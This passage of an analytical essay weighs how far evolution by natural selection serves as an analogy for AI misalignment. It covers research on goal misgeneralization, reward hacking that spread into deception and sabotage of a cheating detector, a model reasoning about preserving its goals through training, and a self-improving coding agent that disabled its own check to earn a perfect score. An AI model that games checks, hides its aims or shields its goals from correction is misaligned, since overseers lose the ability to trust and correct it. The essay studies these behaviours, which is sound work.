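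Hendrycks also considers whether AI might evolve to be kind to humans, as animals sometimes evolve to help one another. Kin selection would favour AI systems that help similar AI systems rather than people. Reciprocity depends on both sides having something to offer, and humans may have less and less to offer AI.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) summarises a reply he wrote with fellow philosopher Simon Friederich. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dogs do too, and most dogs are not selfish. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich expect selfishness from blind selection, in which whatever survives and reproduces goes on to the next round. They call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates, whereas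 AI is fully domesticated. People decided to build GPT-5 and removed behaviour that customers disliked; it was not the offspring of a GPT-4 that had outcompeted its rivals in the wild.

Boudry thinks competition between companies does not change this if customers want safe products. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Even a hostile government has no use for a weapon that might attack its owner. But Boudry doesn't think domestication is always thorough, since cattle still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. He also agrees with Hendrycks that letting superintelligent machines fight and reproduce without human control could be very dangerous.

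Boudry and Friederich are right that Lewontin's conditions do not imply selfishness. The comparison with airlines is weaker, because everyone can see a plane crash and it kills the airline's own customers. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to negotiate with suppliers, and the agent wins better terms by lying. The company may never find out, and may not object if it does, because other people bear the losses. The agent's makers then sell more copies. Muir's problem arises here too, since domestication produces whatever the selectors reward, which may be bullying if they count only their own gains. Hendrycks could therefore be right about the result even while people decide which models to build. Human control over AI reproduction may also weaken as AI systems help to design their successors.

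### When human help favours aligned AI

Lo and Zhao, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, study when selection would favour AI that benefits people. In their mathematical model, a lineage is a family of AI systems with many copies. An aligned copy uses some of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed copy uses all of them to spread. If the service simply makes humanity richer, every lineage gains, including those that contributed nothing, but the helpful lineage has fewer resources left for spreading. For alignment to spread, human support must reach aligned systems and not others.

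This support can take the form of rescue. Occasionally a shock, such as a power failure or a flaw in the shared software, hits every copy in a lineage at once, and people choose which copies to restore. Let p be the chance of a shock in each training cycle, c the share of its resources that an aligned copy gives up, and f the share of copies that are aligned. In the simplest case, people restore all the aligned copies and no others, and the lineage cannot restore itself:

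1. In a shock, the lineage's size is multiplied by an amount proportional to f.
2. In a normal cycle, it is multiplied by an amount proportional to 1 − fc.
3. Growth compounds, so in the long run the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth takes over. Apart from a constant, this average is p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − fc).
4. The average is highest when p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − fc), which simplifies to f = p/c.

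If there is a 2% chance of a shock and aligned copies reproduce 10% less in normal times, selection favours a lineage in which 20% of the copies are aligned. The aligned copies slow the lineage's growth but protect it from extinction if a shock occurs.

In practice people will make mistakes, and a lineage may be able to restore some of its own copies. Suppose people restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, and write h for the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of the human capacity. The favoured share becomes

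f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative. For the same shock and cost, the formula gives:

| Accuracy of human support (s) | Capacity for self-restoration (h) | Aligned share (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

Alignment disappears even when people are right 85% of the time or a lineage can do only a quarter of what people can do to restore it.

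Rewards in normal times can achieve more than rescue. Suppose people give the copies they support extra growth, equal to a fraction B of a copy's normal growth. Selection then favours full alignment whenever (2s − 1)B ≥ c, where s is the accuracy of human support and c is the fraction of growth a copy loses by being aligned. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in place of relatedness. At 90% accuracy and a 10% loss, a reward of 12.5% is enough. This partly supports Boudry, because customers who pay more for well-behaved AI are giving such a reward, provided they can tell which systems behave well.

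Lo and Zhao also identify ways the support could fail. As AI systems multiply, a fixed amount of human help has to cover more of them, so each copy's own ability to recover matters more. Telling good systems from bad ones takes effort, and people who make no effort share the benefits. In their model, careful and careless people are inherited types that compete over human generations, which is a slow and rather unlikely process, but companies could start to neglect careful testing for the same reason within a few years. When tests are imperfect, penalties for bad behaviour that are too heavy make faking good behaviour or escaping control more advantageous than behaving well.

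The model's percentages are not forecasts, because they are not based on data about how often such shocks occur or how much of a disadvantage alignment is. The model also assumes that copies within a lineage choose independently. If they all acted alike, as copies of one AI model might, selection would generally favour a lineage that was either wholly aligned or wholly self-directed.

Partial alignment does not guarantee that humans survive. If each aligned copy did as much good as each self-directed copy did harm, a lineage with 20% aligned copies would do four times as much harm as good. In the model, AI that cannot restore itself never drives humanity to extinction, because a shrinking human population can rescue fewer copies, so the AI population shrinks too. This protection ends once AI can grow without human help.

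## How far training a neural network resembles natural selection

Customers, governments and rescuers choose among AI models that developers have already trained, and that training mainly determines how the models behave. Human goals are a warning about AI if training shapes a network roughly as natural selection shaped the human mind. Gradient descent, the standard training method, is mathematically related to selection, but the two differ in ways that affect how far the warning applies.

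### Two ways of climbing the same hill

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that training a neural network resembles evolution more than learning. Under a few assumptions, selection changes a trait, on average, along the slope of fitness, and gradient descent calculates the same change much faster.

The toy network with a single weight, w, shows how this works. It should turn 2 into 6, and its error is (2w − 6)². Suppose half of a population of these networks have w = 0.9 and half have w = 1.1, and each leaves offspring in proportion to 100 minus its error. The errors are 17.64 and 14.44, so the fitnesses are 82.36 and 85.56. The second type gains a little ground, which raises the average weight from 1 to about 1.002. When the differences between types are small, the Price equation gives a general rule:

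change in mean w ≈ variance of w × slope of fitness ÷ mean fitness

Here the variance is 0.01, the slope is 16 and the mean fitness is about 84, which gives 0.0019. Gradient descent moved the weight in the same direction, but from 1 to 1.8 in a single step, because it calculates the slope instead of relying on the variants that happen to exist.

Natural selection and neural network training both keep whatever improves the score, regardless of why it does. The misalignment argument depends on this resemblance. A drive that raises fitness spreads whether or not it is a desire for descendants. Likewise, training keeps a change that lowers a network's error whether or not it brings the network's goal closer to what the developers want.

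### What each process changes

Natural selection changes genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself, whereas gradient descent directly changes the network that acts. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu consider this difference critical in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three run Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI agents.

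The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing even one bit for each would take more than 10,000 times the genome's capacity, so genes cannot specify most of what an adult knows and wants. Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to training a program that then trains a network. They find it unsurprising that such a network would develop quirks nobody could predict from the outer program's objective, and they think this reveals little about a network that developers train directly.

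This difference supports the critics of the analogy, but developers can be able to change every weight without knowing which ones to change. Gradient descent adjusts whichever weights reduce the error, and the weights that store a goal are not labelled.

An unfinished essay, *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, also makes an argument about mesa-optimizers, which are networks that run their own search. A gene acts repeatedly during a lifetime, so one mutation can start a process that repeats, such as learning from reward. Most language models use each weight only once in producing a token, so a network would have to build every round of a search separately. The essay's author abandoned it after finding research in which small transformers had learned a form of gradient descent, but later decided that this did not refute the argument. A simpler reason to doubt the argument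 is that a language model reads its own output before it produces the next token. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so they can repeat a step as often as they need to.

Each life also gives selection little information. An animal's number of offspring is a single number that reflects everything it did and everything that happened to it, including bad luck. The first stage of training a language model measures its error on every token it predicts, and each error shows which way to adjust every weight. Developers can therefore remove an unwanted behavior far faster than selection could.

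This extra precision gives developers more control over what a model does in training. But it does not help them tell apart two goals that earn the same score, and the model learns the flaws in the score as efficiently as everything else. The later stages of training are often less precise. A coding agent may work for hours and receive only a pass or fail at the end, and a pass strengthens everything the agent did along the way, including any cheating. Reinforcement learning on long tasks therefore resembles natural selection more closely than predicting text does.

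### Whether the learner can represent the target

Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, argues that natural selection could not have made people value inclusive genetic fitness, however strongly it favoured fitness. Selection can only work on differences between individuals, and ancestral humans did not differ in how much they valued inclusive fitness, because none of them had the concept.

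Alex Turner, an alignment researcher whom Pope quotes, similarly argues that if a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, a person who never thinks about fitness can never learn to value it. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that nothing early humans saw or heard could have taught them about DNA, so genes would have had to build a model of it into the brain. A drive to seek food needs far fewer genetic instructions, because people can see, smell and taste food.

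Language models have already read about kindness when developers start training them to be kind. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used* suggests a way to use this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people's ratings supply the reward. According to the essay, training strengthens whatever process inside the model produced the rewarded answer. If developers first get the model to write as a very kind person and then reward a good answer, they may strengthen the kindness, whereas presenting the same answer without that preparation may only make pleasant words more likely.

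The essay also warns that, in this kind of training, a model clever enough to work out what its trainers want to hear may give a good answer because they want to hear it. The reward will then strengthen that calculation rather than kindness. The essay therefore recommends starting the training while a model is still fairly weak.

A commenter replied that ancestral humans did have a usable target, because they could count their grandchildren. The number of grandchildren is an excellent guide to fitness, yet selection did not make people want as many as possible. The commenter would feel happier with two than with none, but not happier with a hundred, and cares more from day to day about reading books. Several things could explain this:

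- Planning for grandchildren took more thought than it was worth.
- Ancestral humans were not good enough at long-term planning.
- Selection could only modify drives that already existed.
- Genes had no easy way to strengthen this particular wish.

Only the last of these is clearly specific to genomes. The commenter agrees that a network has fewer steps between its weights and its concepts, and so expects training to do somewhat better than selection did. But the commenter still expects AI to end up with a collection of rough proxies. This is a good reply to the view that having the right concept is enough. Another commenter adds that training could easily strengthen a similar but wrong concept. For example, "text that users would rate as kind" matches real kindness in nearly every training example.

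Learning from human text makes it less likely that a model's goals will be unrecognisable, as Collier argued in her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further, arguing that a model absorbs human values along with human knowledge. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a language model will almost certainly go on to condemn it, because people who write about killing nearly always do. But crime novels are full of criminal plans, which Heylighen says texts seldom contain, and a model that predicts human writing well has to be able to write the villains too. Later training can therefore easily strengthen both the human decency and the human vices that a model learns from text.

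### A lifetime of learning as the closer match

Pope and Byrnes think that writers on both sides have compared the wrong things. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes describes a program that learns to play Pac-Man using two algorithms, one that plays the game and one that edits the player to improve it. In the usual comparison with evolution, the brain is the player and natural selection is the editor. But the brain is itself a learning algorithm, and Byrnes expects that people will themselves write the learning algorithms of future AI. On this view, AI researchers take the place of evolution, and training a model corresponds to one person growing up.

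Pope sets out the match in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a reply to a podcast interview:

| Role | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process, including what counts as a reward | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activity of artificial neurons |

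Genes set some behaviour directly, such as the heartbeat and probably the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. They influence most other behaviour by determining what the brain finds rewarding. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises Byrnes's account of the brain, in which a mostly hardwired "steering subsystem" supplies goals and rewards to a "learning subsystem" that starts out nearly blank.

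On this view, people like ice cream because their genes built a circuit that rewards sugar and fat. When a child eats ice cream, the circuit fires, and the child becomes more likely to seek out ice cream again. The child learns the taste from ice cream itself, rather than being trained on ancestral foods such as gazelle meat and only later encountering desserts. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits that this is hard, because they often use a second network to give the rewards and do not know exactly what it will reward.

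Pope also has practical reasons for preferring the comparison with human learning. Humans evolved only once, and much about their ancestral environment is guesswork, but researchers can study billions of living people with different genes and upbringings. In 2022 he gave human learning about 60% of the weight in his thinking on how training shapes goals, and evolution about 4%. The rest went to other evidence, including economics and experiments on AI. He later moved much of the weight to experiments on AI.

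Human learning is a more encouraging precedent than evolution. Someone who grew up loving dogs and then gained enormous power would be unlikely to wipe them out. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a child raised in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest. The child will very probably think so too. It is less clear that the child would keep this view in new circumstances, since children who emigrate or go to university often give up what their parents taught them.

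The main reply is that people do not simply pursue their brain's rewards either. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* concedes this, noting that most people would refuse to press a button that would flood their brain with as much reward as possible but kill someone they love. Their values came from rewards, but they would not give up those values to get more reward. So even on this mapping, what the learner wants still differs from what the training signal rewards.

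Whether this gap is good depends on what the learner came to value. Developers would welcome an AI that had learned to care about people and would not harm them to raise its own score, but an AI that had learned to care about something else might hold on to that just as firmly when developers tried to correct it.

Rewards chosen on purpose can still lead to behavior the designer did not intend. If someone had designed the human brain 100,000 years ago to produce many descendants, they might have included a taste for sugar, so that people would eat fruit, and curiosity, so that people would explore. Both choices would have been sensible on the savannah. But the designer would be surprised to find people today drinking cola, exploring video game worlds from a sofa, and taking drugs to suppress their hunger. AI developers are in the designer's position, except that they can watch the results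 and change the rewards.

The parts of AI training that correspond to evolution could also change. Pope's claim that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs is reassuring about models that stop learning when developers release them. But if a model keeps learning after release, its users and surroundings supply the rewards, as modern life does for people. If researchers follow Clune and let an automatic search write the learning algorithms, a process much like evolution will do the design work that researchers do now.

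### An agent that ran past the coin

Experiments on neural networks can show whether direct training produces the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) reports some of the best-known examples. One experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The agent was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. After training the agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

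The same team built something close to Hubinger's imaginary maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, an agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers later supplied more keys than chests, the agent often gathered keys it could not use before it opened the remaining chests.

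These agents learned the wrong goal even though they had no genome and no separate inner learning process, and the researchers trained and tested the same network. So goals can diverge for reasons other than genes' indirect control of the brain.

When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often, although it still sometimes did. This remedy was easy because the researchers already knew they had to separate the coin from the right-hand end of the level. CoinRun agents are very simple, and "run to the right" may be closer to a habit than to a goal. They were not trained on any text about what their trainers wanted, so they are a poor guide to language models.

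### Cheating that spread

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models, choosing tasks they knew were open to these tricks. One trick was to make a program quit early with the exit code for success, so that the tests appeared to pass.

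The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about how to hide harmful aims behind a friendly answer. When they asked it to work on the code for their own project, in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating.

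Ordinary training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Three other measures worked better: preventing the model from cheating, using more varied situations in its safety training, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable for the task. With the third measure, the model cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

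In the experiment, rewarding the same cheating had very different effects depending on how the instructions described it. This has no parallel in natural selection, which favours a behaviour that leaves more offspring whatever the animal thinks about it. People learn in a similar way to the model. Someone who bluffs at poker does not usually become a liar at home, but someone who gets away with fraud may come to see himself as a fraudster. The study therefore fits the comparison with human learning better than the one with evolution. It also supports the central worry of the misalignment argument, since training on one thing produced unwanted behaviour of another kind.

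Developers are getting better at repairing faults that they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But this approach requires a reliable measure of the fault, and it may not work as well on much larger models.

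Another recent finding makes AI training look more worrying than evolution. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them. No animal has understood natural selection well enough to protect its drives from it. A model's knowledge of how training works could therefore make bad goals harder to remove, even though knowing what its developers want may make good goals easier to teach.

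Unlike natural selection, developers can test and inspect what they produce, but a review by METR suggests that they cannot yet do it well enough to know what goals their best models have. The October 2026 review covered the part of Anthropic's risk report which claimed that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

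### Whether evidence can count against the argument

Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares protect their theory from evidence about how AI behaves. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training never covered, yet they rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model's friendliness proves little, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone could cast doubt on any behaviour in this way. If a colleague brings home-made cookies to the office, she might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

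A colleague who hands out cookies is a weak comparison for a model that gives friendly answers. People know a good deal about other people's motives from their own, and nobody trained the colleague to hand out cookies by adjusting her brain for months. When developers have rewarded a model for friendly answers, those answers are weaker evidence of its motives than the same words would be from a person.

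The charge is fairer against the strongest version of the theory, which concerns AI so powerful that nobody could stop it. If good behaviour by weaker AI never counts against the theory, no safe test can refute it. Barnett and colleagues deny that there will be a sharp line between AI that people can stop and AI that they can't. They expect AI to spend a long time at intermediate levels of power, like that of Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but far too weak to conquer the world. They think people can find and correct AI's faults during that time.

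The weaker claim, that training a network on one goal can produce a different goal, is easy to test. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019. If the CoinRun agent had turned round and gone to the coin, that would have been evidence against the claim.

Barnett and colleagues' own theory is also hard to disprove. Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement lists six kinds of harmful AI behaviour as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test and antisemitic posts by xAI's Grok. Barnett and colleagues object that all six are distinctly human, since people blackmail one another and some, such as Hitler, have been antisemites. But human writing describes nearly every vice, so almost anything an AI did could count as human. They would need to name some behaviour that would change their minds. Even if they are right, a powerful enough AI with the motives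 of a human blackmailer could do great harm.

### Systems that do not maintain themselves

Heylighen uses evolution to argue the opposite, that AI has little reason to turn against people. A living thing dies unless it keeps taking in food, repairing its parts and getting rid of waste. Natural selection gave organisms what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal signals that rule out a harmful action before it can kill. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Heylighen traces all biological values to such signals, and the desire for power to competition over scarce resources.

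A language model does not maintain itself. If the electricity fails, the model stops, and the data centre's staff restore the supply. Developers and users keep useful models and discard the rest. Heylighen therefore expects AI to be submissive, and worries more about chatbots encouraging people's delusions than about chatbots trying to rule them. Boudry makes the related point that extraterrestrials would probably be competitive and hungry for power, because natural selection is the only known way they could have evolved.

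This is a good reason not to assume that AI has a built-in fear of death or lust for power. But an AI might seek power without any such drive. If a user gives an agent a goal, the agent may find that it can achieve more by getting extra computing power or by preventing anyone from switching it off. Researchers call aims like these instrumental goals.

Heylighen answers that no real system could work out such a plan from scratch. Even a game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Language models avoid searching through so many possibilities by going straight to the steps that people would find plausible, and Heylighen thinks that those steps also reflect human values.

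The argument rules out a machine that considers every possibility, but a machine can make dangerous plans without doing so. Chess programs beat every human player without examining all 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves. A dishonest employee can think of destroying evidence without listing every alternative, and language models have been trained on text about many people who did. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation had no bodies to maintain, but having a task and a grader was enough to lead hundreds of them to do something their developers did not want. GLM-5.3 likewise reasoned about preserving goals, though it has no metabolism.

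Heylighen's two main claims are also in tension. The first is that nothing in the training of AI would give it a desire for power, and the second is that models absorb human values from what people write. If models absorb human kindness this way, they can presumably absorb ambition too.

### Whether evolution is still needed

Pope argues that once people know why human development took the course it did, and that the cause is missing from AI, they should stop citing evolution, even as an illustration. He makes this argument about the sudden growth of human abilities, but he takes the same view of human goals.

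For current systems, Pope is largely right. But AI shares at least one likely cause of human misalignment, because different goals can earn the same score in a neural network too. CoinRun shows this more directly than contraception does, and the Anthropic study shows how unwanted behaviour can arise in a model that already understands what people want. Someone who knows these experiments can make the argument for misalignment, or argue that the problem is manageable, without mentioning evolution.

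Direct evidence is weaker for AI systems far more capable than any tested so far. METR's reassurance rested mainly on the limits of current models, so it will count for less as models become more capable. Humans are the only known minds to have far outgrown the conditions that shaped them, and defenders of the analogy can cite this in its favor. But humans are a single case, and the process that produced them could not inspect or correct its results, so they deserve only a little weight in a forecast of what AI will do.

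The comparison with evolution is more useful as a guide to what developers should test. Sex and reproduction had nearly always gone together until contraception separated them and showed which one people wanted. The CoinRun experiment did the same by separating the coin from the end of the level. Developers can look for other pairs that training has never separated, such as pleasing users and helping them, and test which one a model pursues when it cannot have both. The test may fail if the model recognises it and hides which one it pursues.

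## Coding agents that rewrite themselves, where both arguments apply

Developers can design a test that separates two goals only if they have some idea of what their system might have learned. This is harder with an open-ended search, because the people who start it do not know what it will produce. In 2020 Ecoffet, Clune, Lehman and other open-endedness researchers applied the alignment argument to their own field. Since 2025, researchers have built coding agents that edit their own programs and keep a growing collection of the results, so people on both sides can check their arguments against the same systems.

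### Three levels of goals

Ecoffet and colleagues separate three things that people may mean by the goal of a search:

- Ideal objective: what the experimenter really wants, which usually includes not hurting anyone.
- Explicit incentives: the pressures that the search applies in practice.
- Agent incentives: what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn for themselves.

A designer who wants a clean floor might reward a robotic vacuum cleaner for the dirt it collects. The robot may then puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever. This is reward hacking, a mismatch between the ideal objective and the explicit incentive. Inner misalignment, by contrast, is a mismatch between the explicit incentive and the agent's own incentive.

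In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but does not design the products. They expect this indirectness to make open-ended search harder to control.

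They apply the scheme to evolution by imagining that someone started it to produce beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, not to be intelligent or beneficial, yet it produced humans. Human incentives then diverged from it. The paper notes that in rich countries, more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

### Whether an AI should outgrow its incentives

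Ecoffet and colleagues see much good in this divergence, which alignment writers treat as a warning. Reason evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce. People then used it to ask where their desires came from and whether those desires were worth having, and built institutions that serve other ends. A society organised purely to maximise reproduction would get rid of creativity, justice and deep intellectual work as inefficient. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that "nearly everything of moral worth results from humanity transcending the explicit incentives" of evolution. It may therefore be desirable for the products of an open-ended search to transcend their own incentives.

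Humans are bound to approve of having diverged from what evolution selected for, because they judge the divergence by the values it left them with. If an AI trained to look after people came to care only about paperclips, it would have the same reason to approve of its own divergence. The people who build an AI would be in evolution's position, but unlike evolution, they have wishes that the AI could fail to fulfill.

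The claim also overstates the role of escape. The paper lists love among the things worth pursuing, but love of one's children is a proxy drive that selection favoured. People then extended it to adopted children and strangers, and kept valuing it when it no longer increased their fitness.

A weaker claim is easier to defend: when designers choose a bad explicit incentive, an agent that outgrows it might be better than one that follows it faithfully. This could be true of an AI that slave owners had trained on their approval. But abandoning a bad incentive helps only if the agent moves closer to what its designers ideally wanted, or to what is right. Humans approve of their own values, but the approval of one species is not evidence that agents usually move in that direction.

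Ecoffet and colleagues leave room for this objection. They find strong support for the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They accept that it seems possible to build a superintelligent paperclip maker, even though humans can partly outgrow their inborn desires. Agents might be more likely to reason their way to human moral judgements if some ethical rules are objectively true, but philosophers disagree about whether any are. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations and do not claim to know whether anyone can reconcile creativity with control.

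Clune had raised a different worry in his 2019 paper on AI-generating algorithms. Such an algorithm is meant to start a runaway process that produces something more intelligent than its makers, and it might go from unimpressive to powerful quite suddenly once the right parts were in place. Clune thought this made the approach more dangerous than building AI by hand. He published anyway, arguing that people would probably pursue the approach if it was the fastest, and that society would be better prepared if it knew the risks.

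### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system. For example, an extra tool may help one language model and hinder another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Clune co-authored, replaced the proof with a test.

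Their coding agent consists of a language model and a Python program that gives the model instructions and tools. The system rewrites the program but never changes the model, which in the main experiment was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers are more likely to be chosen, and agents that already have many working offspring are less likely, but every agent keeps some chance.
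2. Examine the parent's record on a set of coding tasks and propose one new feature.
3. Have the parent add the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

For an agent, editing its own program is a coding task, so the researchers expected an agent that got better at coding to get better at improving itself. They ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The table gives the best scores on the tasks used during the search, along with those of three altered versions.

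| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, which includes many tasks the search had not used, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents had learned to view and replace particular lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose among them.

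Without the archive, one bad change made every later version worse, and the system made almost no progress. When the system kept the archive but always built on the best agent, it scored 39.7% on SWE-bench, so more than half of the archive's benefit came from being able to return to a good version. The score was ten points higher when the system could also build on agents that were not the best. Two of the winning agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, as Stanley and Lehman's idea of stepping stones predicts.

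The improvements did not always carry over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0%. The final Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Much of what the search found on Polyglot may therefore have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

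### A perfect score for switching off the check

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to fix a fault in the language model. When the log of its work became very long, the model sometimes made up a test run with passing results instead of running the tests. The researchers had the agent's program add special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. An agent could score at most 2 points.

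Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Its ancestors had become better at logging tool use and detecting invented results, and had tried removing those results from the text. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two changes, but it had not solved the problem. It had removed the markers that the check looked for, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The researchers had hidden the check's code from the agents, and reported that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

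The edit replaced the markers with a tidier log format, so it may not have been a deliberate trick. The search would have rewarded the edit whether or not it was deliberate. Hintze's self-copying programs, which had no intentions, similarly disabled the line of code that caused mutations. In the terms of Ecoffet and colleagues, the ideal objective was an agent that did not invent results, and the explicit incentive was a score that fell when the check found markers. This makes the case reward hacking rather than inner misalignment.

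Open-endedness researchers can cite the archive, and alignment researchers can cite the disabled check. But the Darwin Gödel Machine differs from natural evolution in a way that matters to both arguments. It ranks every agent by a benchmark score that people chose, whereas natural selection had no single score for ranking all organisms. Its success therefore supports keeping a varied collection while pursuing an objective, not searching without one. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks change along with the agents, which would bring the system closer to a "true" open-ended process. The experiment also provides little evidence about how goals diverge, because the language model stayed frozen. The search could change the model's tools and instructions, but not whatever drives it had acquired in training.

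### Successors that edit more of themselves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that proposes each new feature, and the agents could not change it. The system also depended on coding skill being useful for self-improvement, whereas getting better at a task like writing poetry would not make an agent better at editing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both limits by combining the part that does the task and the part that proposes improvements in one program that can rewrite all of itself.

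They tested it on predicting whether a conference had accepted an AI paper, and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs. A perfect score for paper review is 1.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
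| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |

The zero scores on paper review exaggerate the differences. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning the right format. The advantage over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant. But the archive again made a clear difference, this time over repeated runs.

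The skill of improving also transferred to a new task. The researchers took improvers that had evolved on these two tasks and had them develop agents for grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds the evolved improvers raised the score from 0 to 0.63, while the original improver typically made no improvement. The evolved improvers had begun to keep records of past scores and to write notes for later generations. According to one note, a recent change had gone too far, so that the paper reviewer now accepted 94% of submissions. Later agents could start from what earlier ones had learned, as humans do through culture, though on a small scale.

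*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later paper on automated algorithm design, describes such programs as "fully open-ended". Zhang and colleagues are more careful, saying that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The tasks, the language model and the evaluation were fixed, as was the way parents were chosen in the main experiments. They ran the agents' code in sealed-off environments and kept the final test tasks hidden, but concede that agents could still game the training score. They also warn that such systems could eventually change faster than people can inspect them.

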